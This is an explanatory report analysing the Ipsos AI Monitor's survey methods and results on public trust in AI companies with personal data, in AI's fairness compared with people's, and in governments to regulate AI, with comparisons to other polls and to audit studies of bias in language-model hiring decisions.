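# Ipsos AI Monitor: public trust in companies, in AI's fairness and in government regulation of AI

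## How the survey works and what its trust questions ask

The Ipsos AI Monitor is an international opinion survey about artificial intelligence (AI). Ipsos, a market research company, runs it on Global Advisor, its online survey platform. In each recent round, the company has interviewed about 23,000 adults in some 30 countries. Respondents say whether AI excites them or makes them nervous and what they expect it to do to their jobs. The trust questions cover companies that use AI and the personal data they hold, the fairness of AI itself, and governments as regulators of AI.

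Ipsos produced the first edition for the World Economic Forum and launched it in January 2022 with the press release *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022). The survey has run yearly since 2023. This report refers to each edition by its year of publication, though the interviews for the first edition took place in 2021.

| Edition | Fieldwork | Countries | Respondents | Interviews in India |
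|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 November – 3 December 2021 | 28 | 19,504 | online |
| 2023 | 26 May – 9 June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 | mostly face-to-face |
| 2024 | 19 April – 3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 | mostly face-to-face |
| 2025 | 21 March – 4 April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | mostly face-to-face |
| 2026 | 20 March – 3 April 2026 | about 30 | about 23,000 | online |

### The trust statements

For every trust question, respondents read a statement and say how much they agree or disagree with it. The statements have changed, with the largest change between the first and second editions.

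In the first edition, reported in Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), respondents read a short definition of AI ("computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence") and then eight statements. Only one was about trust: "I trust companies that use artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies". On average across the 28 countries, half of respondents agreed.

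The statement compares trust in companies that use AI with trust in other companies, so agreement with it shows little about how much people trust either. Someone who trusts no company at all can agree, while someone who trusts most companies a great deal, but those that use AI slightly less, should disagree. The statement therefore can't serve as the starting point for the later series. The data-protection statement that Ipsos introduced in 2023 also averaged 50%, but only by coincidence.

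The 2023 edition added two statements that Ipsos has kept. One reads "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". The other is about trusting AI "to not discriminate or show bias towards any group of people". *AI is making the world more nervous*, Ipsos' article on the 2023 findings, gives results for both, and the 2024 report prints the 2023 figures beside its own.

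A year later, *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024* (Ipsos, 2024) added a companion statement, "I trust people not to discriminate or show bias towards any group of people", so that trust in AI's fairness could be compared with trust in people's. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2025* (Ipsos, 2025) added the last of the trust statements, "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly", with the name of the respondent's own country in the gap. Ipsos wanted to explain why some countries are so much more nervous about AI than others, and low trust in regulators was one possible reason. The international reports of 2024 and 2026 do not include this statement, so there is only one year of results and no trend can be measured.

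All of these statements leave much to the respondent's interpretation. Protecting personal data might mean keeping hackers out, not selling the data, or not training a model with it. "Artificial intelligence" might mean a chatbot or a system that screens loan applications. Charles Lau and Alvin Nugroho of the polling company Gallup write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness and use of AI differ so much by country that a question that is easy to follow in one place may confuse people in another. The 2025 edition of the AI Monitor asked people in both Indonesia and Japan whether they trusted AI, though 91% of Indonesians and only 41% of Japanese said they had a good understanding of what it is.

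### From an answer to a published figure

The Ipsos AI Monitor asks people whether they agree that companies using AI will protect their data. Ipsos aims to survey about 500 people in some countries, including Sweden, and about 1,000 in others, with larger samples in 2025 for Japan (2,000) and India (2,200). It does not explain in the Monitor's methodology notes how it finds these people. For a separate 17-country poll on AI that Google commissioned, Ipsos (2024), in *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey*, listed its own online panels, the panels of partner firms and river sampling, which means inviting people who happen to be visiting a website. The Monitor may not use the same mixture, but its online platform still depends on people who are willing to take surveys.

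Ipsos then weights each national sample so that its demographic make-up matches the latest census. If people under 35 are 20% of the sample but 30% of the country's adults, each of their answers counts one and a half times. This corrects the age imbalance, but not any difference in how young people who take online surveys and those who don't feel about technology.

Ipsos then calculates the agree share by counting everyone who agrees, strongly or not. Because the share of respondents who neither agree nor disagree varies by country, Ipsos also publishes net agreement, which is the agree share minus the share who disagree. Countries can rank differently on the two measures. On data protection in 2024, Japan had the lowest agree share, at 27%, one point below Canada. But a quarter of Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, and Canada ranked last on net agreement, nine points below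 Japan.

Finally, Ipsos averages the national figures, giving every country the same weight, so Singapore affects the result as much as India, which has well over a billion people. Ipsos states in the methodology note for the 2025 edition that the average "is not intended to suggest a total result". In the introduction to the 2024 report, however, Ipsos writes that 54% of "global citizens" trust AI not to discriminate. That figure is the average of the national agree shares, not the share of people worldwide who agree.

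### Connected samples

Ipsos regards its samples as representative of adults under 75 in 17 of the 30 countries in the 2025 edition, including Sweden, Japan, Germany and the United States. It does not regard them as representative in five Latin American countries (Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru), four Southeast Asian ones (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), Ireland, Türkiye and South Africa, where respondents are more urban, more educated or better off than the population as a whole. Ipsos advises reading the results from these 12 countries as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. In India, the sample comes from the upper and middle social classes of cities and towns.

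A comparison between Indonesia and Sweden sets well-connected Indonesians beside Swedes in general. This probably makes Indonesia look more trusting than it is, because trust rises with education and income. The 2022 report has the clearest figures. In it, 56% of highly educated respondents and 45% of those with little education agreed with the old statement that they trust AI companies as much as other companies. The gap between high and low incomes was 10 points.

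In 2025 Indonesia and Sweden were 43 points apart on data protection. Even if the Indonesian sample held only highly educated people and the country only people with little schooling, correcting for education would remove just 11 points of that gap. However, that correction relies on differences between education groups among people who answer online surveys, averaged over many countries, and Indonesians who never go online may fall well outside that pattern. The broad contrast between Indonesia and Sweden still looks reliable, but the order of countries a few points apart looks unreliable when only one of them has a sample drawn from its more connected population.

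### Two breaks between editions

A country average can change without anyone changing their mind, simply because the list of countries changes. China was in the 2022 edition, absent in 2023, back in 2024 and gone again in 2025. New Zealand took part in 2023 and 2024 only, out of the first four editions, and Switzerland joined in 2024. Russia and Saudi Arabia dropped out after 2022, while Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore came in. (The 2024 methodology note even gives an age range for Israel, though the report contains no Israeli results.)

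A matched-country average includes only countries present in every edition being compared, which removes the effect of changes in the country list. The published average for nervousness about AI fell from 52% to 50% between 2023 and 2024. But China joined the survey in 2024, and at 34% it was among the least nervous countries. Across the 30 countries in both editions, the average of the national figures fell from 51.9% to 51.0%, so about half of the apparent decline came from the change in countries.

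The second break is in India, where Ipsos changed its interview method. It interviewed people online for the 2022 edition, mostly face-to-face from 2023 to 2025, and online again in 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, about 1,800 of the 2,200 Indian interviews were face-to-face, although the chart footers in both reports describe the whole sample as "online adults". Face-to-face interviews reach people whom online panels miss, and an interviewer's presence can make respondents more agreeable or more reluctant to admit distrust. A change in India's figure between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from opinion, method or both, and readers can't tell which from the two figures alone.

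Ipsos seems to have met this problem before. It reported that nervousness rose by 12 points between the first two editions across the 24 countries in both, but 25 countries appear in both lists. The country left out is most likely India, where the method had just changed. The average rise in the national figures is 11.6 points without India, which rounds to the reported 12, and 11.4 with it. Leaving India out also makes sense when comparing 2025 with 2026. Including it would have little effect, though, since a false shift of 15 points in one country moves a 30-country average by half a point.

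### Testing a change

With its online polls Ipsos gives a credibility interval, its estimate of their precision: ±3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and ±5 for one of 500 (±4.8 in the 2022 report). A change between two editions involves two samples, each with its own error, so the interval for the change is wider than either. The intervals combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

- two samples of 500: √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points
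- two samples of 1,000: √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 points

Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose from 51% to 60% in Chile and from 48% to 54% in Mexico, with samples of about 500 in each country. Chile's nine-point rise is statistically significant at the usual 95% level, but Mexico's six-point rise is not and may be noise. Even Chile's result calls for some caution, because anyone who checks 30 countries at that level should expect one or two to pass by chance. The same test applies to a gap between two countries in one edition.

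The average across countries is much more precise than a single country's figure, because the errors of 30 separate samples largely cancel. Ipsos publishes no margin of error for this average, but the same calculation gives roughly ±0.8 points for one edition and ±1.1 for a change between two. In 2024 Ipsos dismissed the two-point fall in nervousness as "well within the margins". The fall was larger than the ±1.1 margin for a change in the average, but Ipsos's conclusion still holds because the fall shrinks to about one point in the matched comparison.

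These credibility intervals give a weaker guarantee than a classical margin of error. When a pollster draws names at random from a complete list of the population, probability theory can be used to calculate how far the sample is likely to stray, without assumptions about who the people are. Online panels consist of volunteers and exclude people without internet access, so a credibility interval holds only if the volunteers resemble everyone else after weighting. If they are slightly fonder of technology than the general public, a sample of 10,000 would give a tiny interval around the wrong number. Such bias affects trends less than levels, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out when one edition's results are subtracted from the next's.

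### The habit of agreeing

Some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness or to finish the questionnaire sooner. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Agreeing with any of the Monitor's trust statements counts as trust, so if acquiescence is more common in some countries than in others, it will raise those countries in every trust ranking.

Researchers usually measure people's habit of agreeing with survey statements by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its reverse. If the shares who agree with each add up to much more than 100%, some people must be agreeing out of habit. Ipsos has no reversed trust statement, but it asks everyone whether AI products make them excited and whether they make them nervous, which is a rough substitute.

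In the 2025 edition, the two agree shares add up to 137 in Thailand, 132 in Malaysia and 130 in India, but 89 in Sweden, 82 in Belgium and 75 in Japan. The ten highest totals all come from India and countries with connected samples. Several of those countries also lead the trust rankings, so acquiescence would push results in the same direction as the connected samples do, widening the gap between trusting and distrustful countries.

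This is only a hint, because a person can be both excited and nervous about AI. A habit of agreeing also can't explain the whole pattern, since it should make Indonesians more likely than Swedes to agree with any statement. Far more Indonesians said that AI excites them (80% against 34%), but fewer said that it makes them nervous (43% against 55%), so they were distinguishing between the two statements.

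Net agreement, the share who agree minus the share who disagree, does not correct for a habit of agreeing. If 5% of a country's respondents agree out of habit when they would otherwise have disagreed, the agree share rises by 5 points and the disagree share falls by 5, so net agreement is 10 points too high.

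## Trust in companies that use AI to protect personal data

In the 2026 edition, an average of 47% of respondents agreed that companies using AI will protect their personal data, and 43% disagreed. Agreement exceeded disagreement by four points, down from six in 2024 and 2025. About three-quarters of respondents in India agreed, compared with about a quarter in France.

| Agree share (%) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
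|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 64 | 60 | 66 | 74 |
| China | – | 66 | – | 73 |
| Thailand | 72 | 68 | 70 | 69 |
| Italy | 59 | 58 | 54 | 61 |
| Indonesia | 68 | 66 | 72 | 58 |
| Singapore | 54 | 56 | 64 | 52 |
| Ireland | 38 | 42 | 39 | 46 |
| Netherlands | 47 | 44 | 39 | 45 |
| Australia | 38 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| South Korea | 40 | 37 | 39 | 36 |
| Japan | 32 | 27 | 31 | 30 |
| Canada | 34 | 28 | 30 | 27 |
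| France | 32 | 35 | 31 | 26 |
| Published country average | 50 | 47 | 48 | 47 |

India's rise in 2026 coincided with its return to online interviews, so it may not reflect any change in opinion. Ipsos left China out of its 2025 report but gave some Chinese figures for that year to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), according to a note in HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Averages in the HAI report may therefore differ from Ipsos's own.

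### Where trust is high and low

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the release page for the newest edition, describes Asia and Latin America as the more enthusiastic regions and Europe and North America as the more nervous ones. Trust on data protection follows that division only in part. The 2025 national figures, averaged by group, show where it breaks down:

| Countries | Average agree share, 2025 (%) |
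|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | 67.0 |
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru | 52.7 |
| Hungary, Italy, Poland, Spain | 52.5 |
| Belgium, France, Germany, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland | 37.0 |
| Australia, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, United States | 33.6 |

Trust in southern and central Europe is about as high as in Latin America, and more than 15 points higher than in northern and western Europe. Ipsos regards its samples in Hungary, Italy, Poland and Spain as representative, so unusually connected respondents can't explain the high trust there. In 2026, trust was higher in Italy, at 61%, than in Indonesia.

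Asia is also split, with trust in South Korea and Japan close to northern European levels. People's excitement about AI products is evidently separate from their trust in the companies behind them. In 2025, South Korea was the fourth most excited of the 30 countries about AI products (69%), yet only 39% of its respondents trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. Hungarians were less excited (44%) but more trusting (55%).

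The English-speaking countries are the least trusting group. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports trust of 37% in Britain, against an average of 47%, and describes a "deep-seated trust deficit". The ten-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, and Britain was already eight points below the average in 2023.

Some of the gap between Southeast Asia and other countries must come from samples of more connected people, but probably less than the 11-point education gap in the first edition suggested. Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) found only a two-point gap on data protection between people with high and low education (50% against 48%). Income mattered more, with 54% of high earners and 47% of low earners agreeing. Having too many graduates in a sample would therefore barely raise a country's figure, while having too many high earners would raise it by a few points.

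### The average over four editions

The published averages of 50%, 47%, 48% and 47% suggest a drop after 2023. The one-point rise in 2025 is a result of rounding. The national figures that Ipsos printed average 47.5% in both 2024 and 2025, so the overall average must have been rounded down to 47% in 2024 and up to 48% in 2025.

The list of countries also changed, so a matched-country average removes that effect by using only countries with results in all four editions. Of the 31 countries in the 2023 edition, Romania was missing in 2024 and New Zealand in 2025. The average also excludes India, because its method changed, which leaves 28 countries. It is the simple mean of the percentages who agreed in each country.

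| Edition | Sum of 28 agree shares | Matched-country average (%) | Published average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,376 | 49.1 | 50 |
| 2024 | 1,312 | 46.9 | 47 |
| 2025 | 1,318 | 47.1 | 48 |
| 2026 | about 1,285 | 45.9 | 47 |

The matched average for 2026 is about a point below the published one, mainly because the published figure includes India and China, the two most trusting countries in the table.

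The average fell by 2.3 points between 2023 and 2024, well outside the margin of about ±1.2 points for a change in a 28-country average. Much of the fall came from four countries: Brazil (56% to 45%), Türkiye (57% to 46%), Poland (55% to 45%) and Malaysia (61% to 52%). By 2025, Malaysia had recovered to 62% and Poland had regained about half its loss, but Brazil and Türkiye had hardly changed.

The latest fall, from 47.1% to 45.9%, is borderline and could be noise. Most of it came from Indonesia and Singapore, which lost 26 points between them, out of a total of about 33 for all 28 countries. Without those two, the average would have fallen by about a quarter of a point. Adding India back would reduce the overall fall from 1.2 points to 0.9.

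Trust has fallen by about three points since 2023, and most of the decline came in the first year. The average answer to this question hardly changed over those three years, even as AI went from a novelty to something many people use at work.

### Which countries changed between 2025 and 2026

In six countries, the change reached or came close to the margin of error for comparing two samples of that country's size. The margin for the Netherlands is based on two different sample sizes, because Ipsos doubled its sample there from 500 to 1,000.

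| Country | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) | Change | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72 | 58 | −14 | ±7.1 | passes |
| Singapore | 64 | 52 | −12 | ±7.1 | passes |
| Italy | 54 | 61 | +7 | ±4.9 | passes |
| Ireland | 39 | 46 | +7 | ±7.1 | borderline |
| Netherlands | 39 | 45 | +6 | ±6.1 | borderline |
| France | 31 | 26 | −5 | ±4.9 | borderline |

France passes by only a tenth of a point on the published figures. Ipsos publishes whole percentages, and rounding can make a change look up to a point larger or smaller than it was. With an error that large, France, Ireland and the Netherlands could each either pass or fail.

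Passing the test is also weaker evidence when 28 countries are tested, since one or two should pass by chance (28 × 0.05 = 1.4). A stricter version, which allows only a 5% chance of any false alarm among all 28, raises the margin to about 11 points for two samples of 500 and about 8 points for two samples of 1,000. Indonesia and Singapore still pass, but Italy does not.

Even a fall too large to be chance can mislead about the longer trend. In Singapore, trust was 54% in 2023, 56% in 2024, 64% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. It had roughly returned to its starting level by 2026, but because the 2025 figure was unusually high, comparing only the last two editions would suggest a collapse. The largest changes tend to involve countries whose earlier result was unusually high or low.

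Italy and the Netherlands look like milder versions of the same pattern, with a dip in 2025 and a return in 2026. Indonesia's 2025 figure was also its highest, but its 58% is eight points below its 2024 result and ten below 2023, both outside the margin. A real loss of trust is therefore most plausible in Indonesia, though a change in the people on Ipsos's panels there could have produced the same numbers. France, nine points below its 2024 result, is the next most plausible case.

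### Younger and older respondents

Ipsos published results by generation for this question in 2023 and 2024. Generation Z refers to people born since about the mid-1990s, and baby boomers to people born in the two decades after the Second World War.

| Agree share (%) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 55 | 49 |
| Millennials | 53 | 51 |
| Generation X | 47 | 46 |
| Baby boomers | 42 | 43 |

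In 2023 trust fell steadily with age, and 13 points separated the youngest generation from the oldest. By 2024 that gap had narrowed to six points, almost entirely because trust fell six points among Generation Z. Millennials had become the most trusting group.

Ipsos noted the fall but gave no sample size for each generation. If Generation Z made up about a fifth of respondents, the margin for a change in its average would be √5 times the margin for everyone, or roughly ±2.5 points. On that assumption, sampling error could explain the changes in the other three generations but not the fall in Generation Z. The slightly different list of countries is unlikely to explain the fall either, since it affected every generation. But this comparison covers only two editions, and one high reading can create an apparent decline, as in Singapore.

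### Which companies, and which data

The phrase "companies that use artificial intelligence" could now describe almost any company, so respondents may have different ones in mind, such as a chatbot maker or a bank that screens card payments for fraud. Someone who disagrees with the statement may distrust AI, or may distrust every business that holds personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

The 2023 edition still included the older statement about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies. In South Korea, 55% agreed with that statement, but only 40% trusted companies that use AI to protect their data. Many South Koreans apparently saw little difference between companies with and without AI, and distrusted both with their data. In the United States, the two figures were 36% and 32%, which fits a more specific distrust of AI. Both interpretations are uncertain because the older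 statement is so ambiguous.

A survey in Australia separates the possibilities better. The country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), asked 1,504 adults in 2026 how trustworthy twelve kinds of organisation are in protecting and using personal information. OAIC's *The role of organisations* gives the results, including these:

| Organisation | Trustworthy (%) | Untrustworthy (%) |
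|---|---|---|
| Health service providers | 74 | 9 |
| Government agencies | 68 | 15 |
| Financial institutions | 59 | 20 |
| Telecommunications providers | 24 | 50 |
| Technology companies | 17 | 60 |
| Retailers | 10 | 61 |
| AI companies | 4 | 78 |
| Social media companies | 3 | 86 |

The OAIC's announcement, *Australians more concerned about privacy as trust in AI languishes, survey finds* (2026), cites the 4% figure as evidence that trust in AI is "at rock bottom". That is fair but incomplete, because only 10% of Australians trust retailers with their data, so much of the distrust has little to do with AI. The share who call an organisation untrustworthy gives a better idea of how much distrust AI adds. It is 17 percentage points higher for AI companies than for retailers, and 18 points higher than for technology companies.

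In the same year, 37% of Australians agreed with Ipsos's statement, about nine times the share who called AI companies trustworthy in OAIC's survey. The answer options can't account for the whole difference. Another 18% of OAIC's respondents rated AI companies as neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and counting all of them as trusting would bring the total only to 22%. The wording is a more likely reason, because Ipsos's statement also covers banks that use AI, and most Australians trust banks with their data. Ipsos's figure is therefore a poor guide to what people think of companies whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

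The two surveys also show different trends. In OAIC's survey, trust in technology companies fell from 39% to 17% between 2023 and 2026, and trust in retailers fell from 30% to 10%. Ipsos's figure for Australia went from 38% to 37% over the same period. A general change in how Australians answer OAIC's questions seems unlikely to explain the falls, because its results for health providers, government agencies and financial institutions barely moved. Trust in particular industries can apparently fall sharply without changing the answers to a question about companies in general.

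Surveys can also isolate views of AI by asking how it would change data security. In February 2026, 71% of American adults said that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure and 3% said more secure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). This is better evidence of worry about AI itself, because even people who already consider their data unsafe with every company can say whether AI would make it less secure. But the answers include worries about criminals who use AI as well as the companies that hold the data.

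The kind of data matters as much as the kind of company. OAIC asked separate groups of about 330 people what information they considered fair to give to each type of organisation. While 88% thought it fair to give medical information to a health provider, only 20% thought it fair to give it to a technology company. Most people (82%) thought it fair to give a technology company an email address, but only 11% said the same of fingerprints or facial images, and 8% of detailed records of the websites and apps they use. A person could reasonably trust a company with their email address but not with the other two kinds of data, yet they can give only one answer to Ipsos's statement for all three.

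## Trust in AI not to discriminate, compared with trust in people

People are more likely to trust AI not to discriminate than to trust that companies using AI will protect their data. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that an average of 55% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate, while 35% disagreed. That is a margin of 20 points, compared with four on data protection. The share who agreed was highest in India and China and lowest in Sweden.

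| Agree share (%) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 66 | 63 | 67 | 80 |
| China | – | 76 | – | 80 |
| Singapore | 63 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Great Britain | 47 | 44 | 38 | 38 |
| Sweden | 33 | 33 | 28 | 33 |
| Published country average | 56 | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Matched-country average | 55.6 | 54.0 | 53.9 | about 54.3 |

The average has barely changed. Across the same 28 matched countries used for data protection, it fell by 1.6 points between 2023 and 2024, slightly more than the ±1.2-point margin, and has stayed close to 54% since.

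Results did change in some countries. In Singapore, trust in AI not to discriminate fell by ten points in 2026, more than the ±7.1 margin for its samples, but this only reversed a ten-point rise in 2025. Trust in people not to discriminate rose by 12 points there in 2025, and trust in companies with personal data rose by eight. Because answers to three such different statements rose together, an unusually trusting sample is a more likely explanation than a change of mind about AI.

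Britain's decline looks more lasting. Trust there fell by nine points in two years, and Ipsos found no recovery in 2026. In Brazil, trust fell from 66% to 56% in 2024 and was 54% in 2025. India's 13-point rise in 2026 again coincided with its return to online interviews.

### Where AI leads and where it doesn't

On the companion statement about trusting people not to discriminate, an average of 45% agreed in 2024 and 2025, and 47% in 2026, so AI's lead over people went from nine points to eight. (A chart in Stanford HAI's 2026 report appears to show 55% for trust in people in 2025. Adding China can't explain the difference, because even unanimous agreement there would have raised the average only to 47%.)

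The 2025 national figures, averaged by group, show that the lead varies enormously:

| Countries | Trust AI (%) | Trust people (%) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru | 64.3 | 45.5 | 18.8 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | 74.3 | 67.0 | 7.3 |
| Belgium, France, Germany, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland | 39.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Australia, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, United States | 38.6 | 37.4 | 1.2 |

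Southeast Asians tended to trust both AI and people not to discriminate, while people in the English-speaking countries tended to trust neither. Latin America was the only region where high trust in AI went with middling trust in people. Trust in AI also exceeded trust in people by 25 points in Poland and 19 in South Korea. Those two countries and the six in Latin America account for 60% of AI's total lead across the 30 countries. In the other 22, the average lead was about five points.

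In 2024 Ireland was the only country where more respondents trusted people than AI not to discriminate, by five points. In 2025 people led in Ireland, Italy and Singapore, by one to three points. In 2026 they led narrowly in seven countries: India, Italy, Singapore, Australia, Great Britain, New Zealand and Belgium.

Sampling error can easily produce leads this small. The same respondents answered both statements, so only those who trust AI but not people, or people but not AI, can create a gap. If a third of a sample of *n* people fall into those two groups, the margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √(0.33 ÷ *n*), or about ±3.6 points for 1,000 respondents and ±5 for 500. On that assumption, even Ireland's lead for people in 2024 was borderline, and all three leads in 2025 were within the margin. The 2026 list also looks more like a set of near-ties than a group of countries that trust people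 more. Ireland is no longer on it, and AI led by one point in India, Australia and Britain in 2025.

### Younger and older respondents

Younger generations are more likely to trust AI to be fair, but they also have more faith in people. Ipsos gives these figures for 2025:

| Agree share (%) | Trust AI | Trust people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 61 | 49 | 12 |
| Millennials | 57 | 47 | 10 |
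| Generation X | 51 | 44 | 7 |
| Baby boomers | 44 | 39 | 5 |

Generation Z was 17 points more trusting of AI than baby boomers were, and 10 points more trusting of people. More than half of the gap in trust in AI may therefore have nothing to do with AI, and could come from a more generous view of fairness in general or a greater readiness to agree with statements. The remaining seven points are better evidence of a difference in attitudes to AI. The pattern was similar in 2024, with gaps of 14 points for AI and six for people.

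### Do people trust AI more than other humans?

Ipsos wrote in its 2024 report that "we actually trust our fellow humans less than we trust the computers", and that in 29 of 32 countries more people think humans are more likely than AI to discriminate.

Ipsos asked respondents whether they agreed with two separate statements, one about AI and one about people, and subtracted one agree share from the other. It didn't ask them to compare the two. A nine-point lead would appear if 9% of respondents trusted only AI and the other 91% gave the same answer to both statements. It would also appear if 30% trusted only AI and 21% trusted only people. The published figures don't show which is the case, so most respondents may see no difference between AI and people.

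Respondents also have different grounds for judging the two statements. "People" covers everyone, so a respondent who has met one bigot has a reason to disagree. Sweden (22%) and the Netherlands (25%) had the lowest trust in people in 2025, though both countries usually rank near the top in surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted. Swedes and the Dutch probably disagree because they know discrimination happens, which is compatible with trusting their neighbours. The statement about AI doesn't specify a use, and many respondents have probably never knowingly seen AI treat anyone unfairly.

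People are warier of AI when a survey question names a specific use. According to the trade publication StaffingHub, the American Staffing Association and The Harris Poll found in 2023 that 49% of employed job seekers considered AI recruiting tools more biased than human recruiters. Respondents in that survey compared AI with people directly, and the result does not fit Ipsos's interpretation. In the Monitor's 2025 edition, screening job applicants was among the uses of AI that made respondents most uncomfortable.

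Even the word "decisions" may affect how people answer. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions", during the same weeks as the Monitor's latest fieldwork. 32% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 56% said not much or not at all. Between 2023 and 2025, 37% to 41% of Americans agreed with Ipsos's broader statement.

However, psychologists have found some support for Ipsos's reading. *For Me or Against Me?*, a paper on reactions to decisions by AI and by humans, cites earlier research in which people generally expected algorithms to discriminate less than humans, and were less outraged when algorithms did discriminate. In the paper's study, people who received an unfavourable decision reacted less negatively if it came from AI, because they assumed AI had been fairer. Some people do believe machines are impartial, then, but that belief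 seems to weaken when they picture a machine judging their job application.

People can trust AI not to discriminate and still want proof. In a US poll by The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition that campaigns on the issue, 75% of adults wanted companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate.

### What tests of AI systems have found

These surveys all record beliefs about bias, whereas Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured bias itself in 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For each of 6,006 real American job postings, they wrote four pairs of fictional applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played a hiring manager and decided, one applicant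 at a time, whether to offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. The test's design was based on an earlier experiment, which found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction among human employers at 108 large American companies.

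Nine of the 13 newer models instead favoured Black-named applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

These results partly support people who trust AI more than humans. In 11 of the 13 newer models, the racial gap was smaller than among employers, although the comparison is rough because models and employers may call back very different shares of applicants. But Ipsos's statement is about AI not discriminating towards *any* group, and most of the models treated otherwise identical applicants differently because of their names.

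Other tests suggest that the result depends heavily on the method. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, also using names to signal race and gender. None of its 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction, and the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference it measured. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) stated each applicant's race and gender outright. On average across 18 models, Black applicants scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than white ones on a 100-point scale, and women scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than men.

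All three studies tested models with short written instructions, whereas an employer would usually buy a complete screening product. They also focused on American racial categories and gender. A respondent in India may be thinking of caste or religion, which these studies did not cover.

Public opinion of AI's fairness doesn't seem to follow measured bias closely. Gao and his colleagues found hiring bias in a 2023 model, but it had disappeared or reversed in the models they tested from 2024 onwards. Over the same period, the Monitor's average trust in AI's fairness fell slightly and then stayed level. Few respondents could have known how the models performed, and most were probably answering from a general impression of machines.

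### Using AI without trusting it

In the 2026 edition, on average, 63% of respondents said they use AI tools they do not always trust, and 31% said they trust the tools enough not to check their work.

The 63% is weaker evidence of distrust than it may appear, because someone who finds a tool reliable nine times out of ten does not *always* trust it and can sensibly keep using it. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports an earlier American poll with blunter wording. Two in three AI users said they don't trust the tools but use them regardless, and 29% said they don't check the work because they trust it. Yet most Americans familiar with AI trusted it to be unbiased. Ipsos found that trust began to fail mainly over privacy, so people who say they distrust AI tools may not be thinking about fairness.

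Agreeing with the statement that drew 31% takes much more trust than agreeing with the Monitor's other trust statements, because it means relying on AI without a safeguard. If Ipsos put both statements to all respondents, at least 24% (55 minus 31) trusted AI to be fair but did not trust it enough to leave its work unchecked.

A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which Stanford HAI summarises, came closer to measuring reliance on AI. It asked employees in 47 countries whether they use AI's output to inform decisions and feel comfortable giving AI the information it needs. It found that 53% trusted AI at work and 58% used it there at least fairly regularly.

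Users can catch many errors by checking an AI's output, for example by comparing a summary with the original document, but they can rarely catch bias this way. They can seldom tell from one hiring decision whether the applicant's name affected it. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs, and the researchers could detect its preference for white names only by comparing thousands of decisions.

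## Trust in governments and companies to regulate AI

People can rarely check for themselves whether an AI system is biased or what a company does with their data, so they rely on others, above all governments, to check. In the 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, on average 54% of respondents said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and 37% said they did not.

| Country | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
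|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81 | 14 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 18 |
| Malaysia | 73 | 19 |
| Chile | 67 | 27 |
| India | 65 | 25 |
| Poland | 61 | 28 |
| Germany | 49 | 42 |
| Netherlands | 48 | 44 |
| Great Britain | 39 | 48 |
| Hungary | 33 | 59 |
| Japan | 32 | 51 |
| United States | 31 | 58 |
| Country average | 54 | 37 |

The seven most trusting countries all have samples that reflect the more connected part of their population, and India comes eighth. Among the countries whose samples Ipsos regards as representative, Poland and Argentina had the most trust, at 61%. The order at the bottom is also uncertain, because the United States, Japan and Hungary are only two points apart and the margin of error for the difference between the American and Hungarian samples is about ±6 points.

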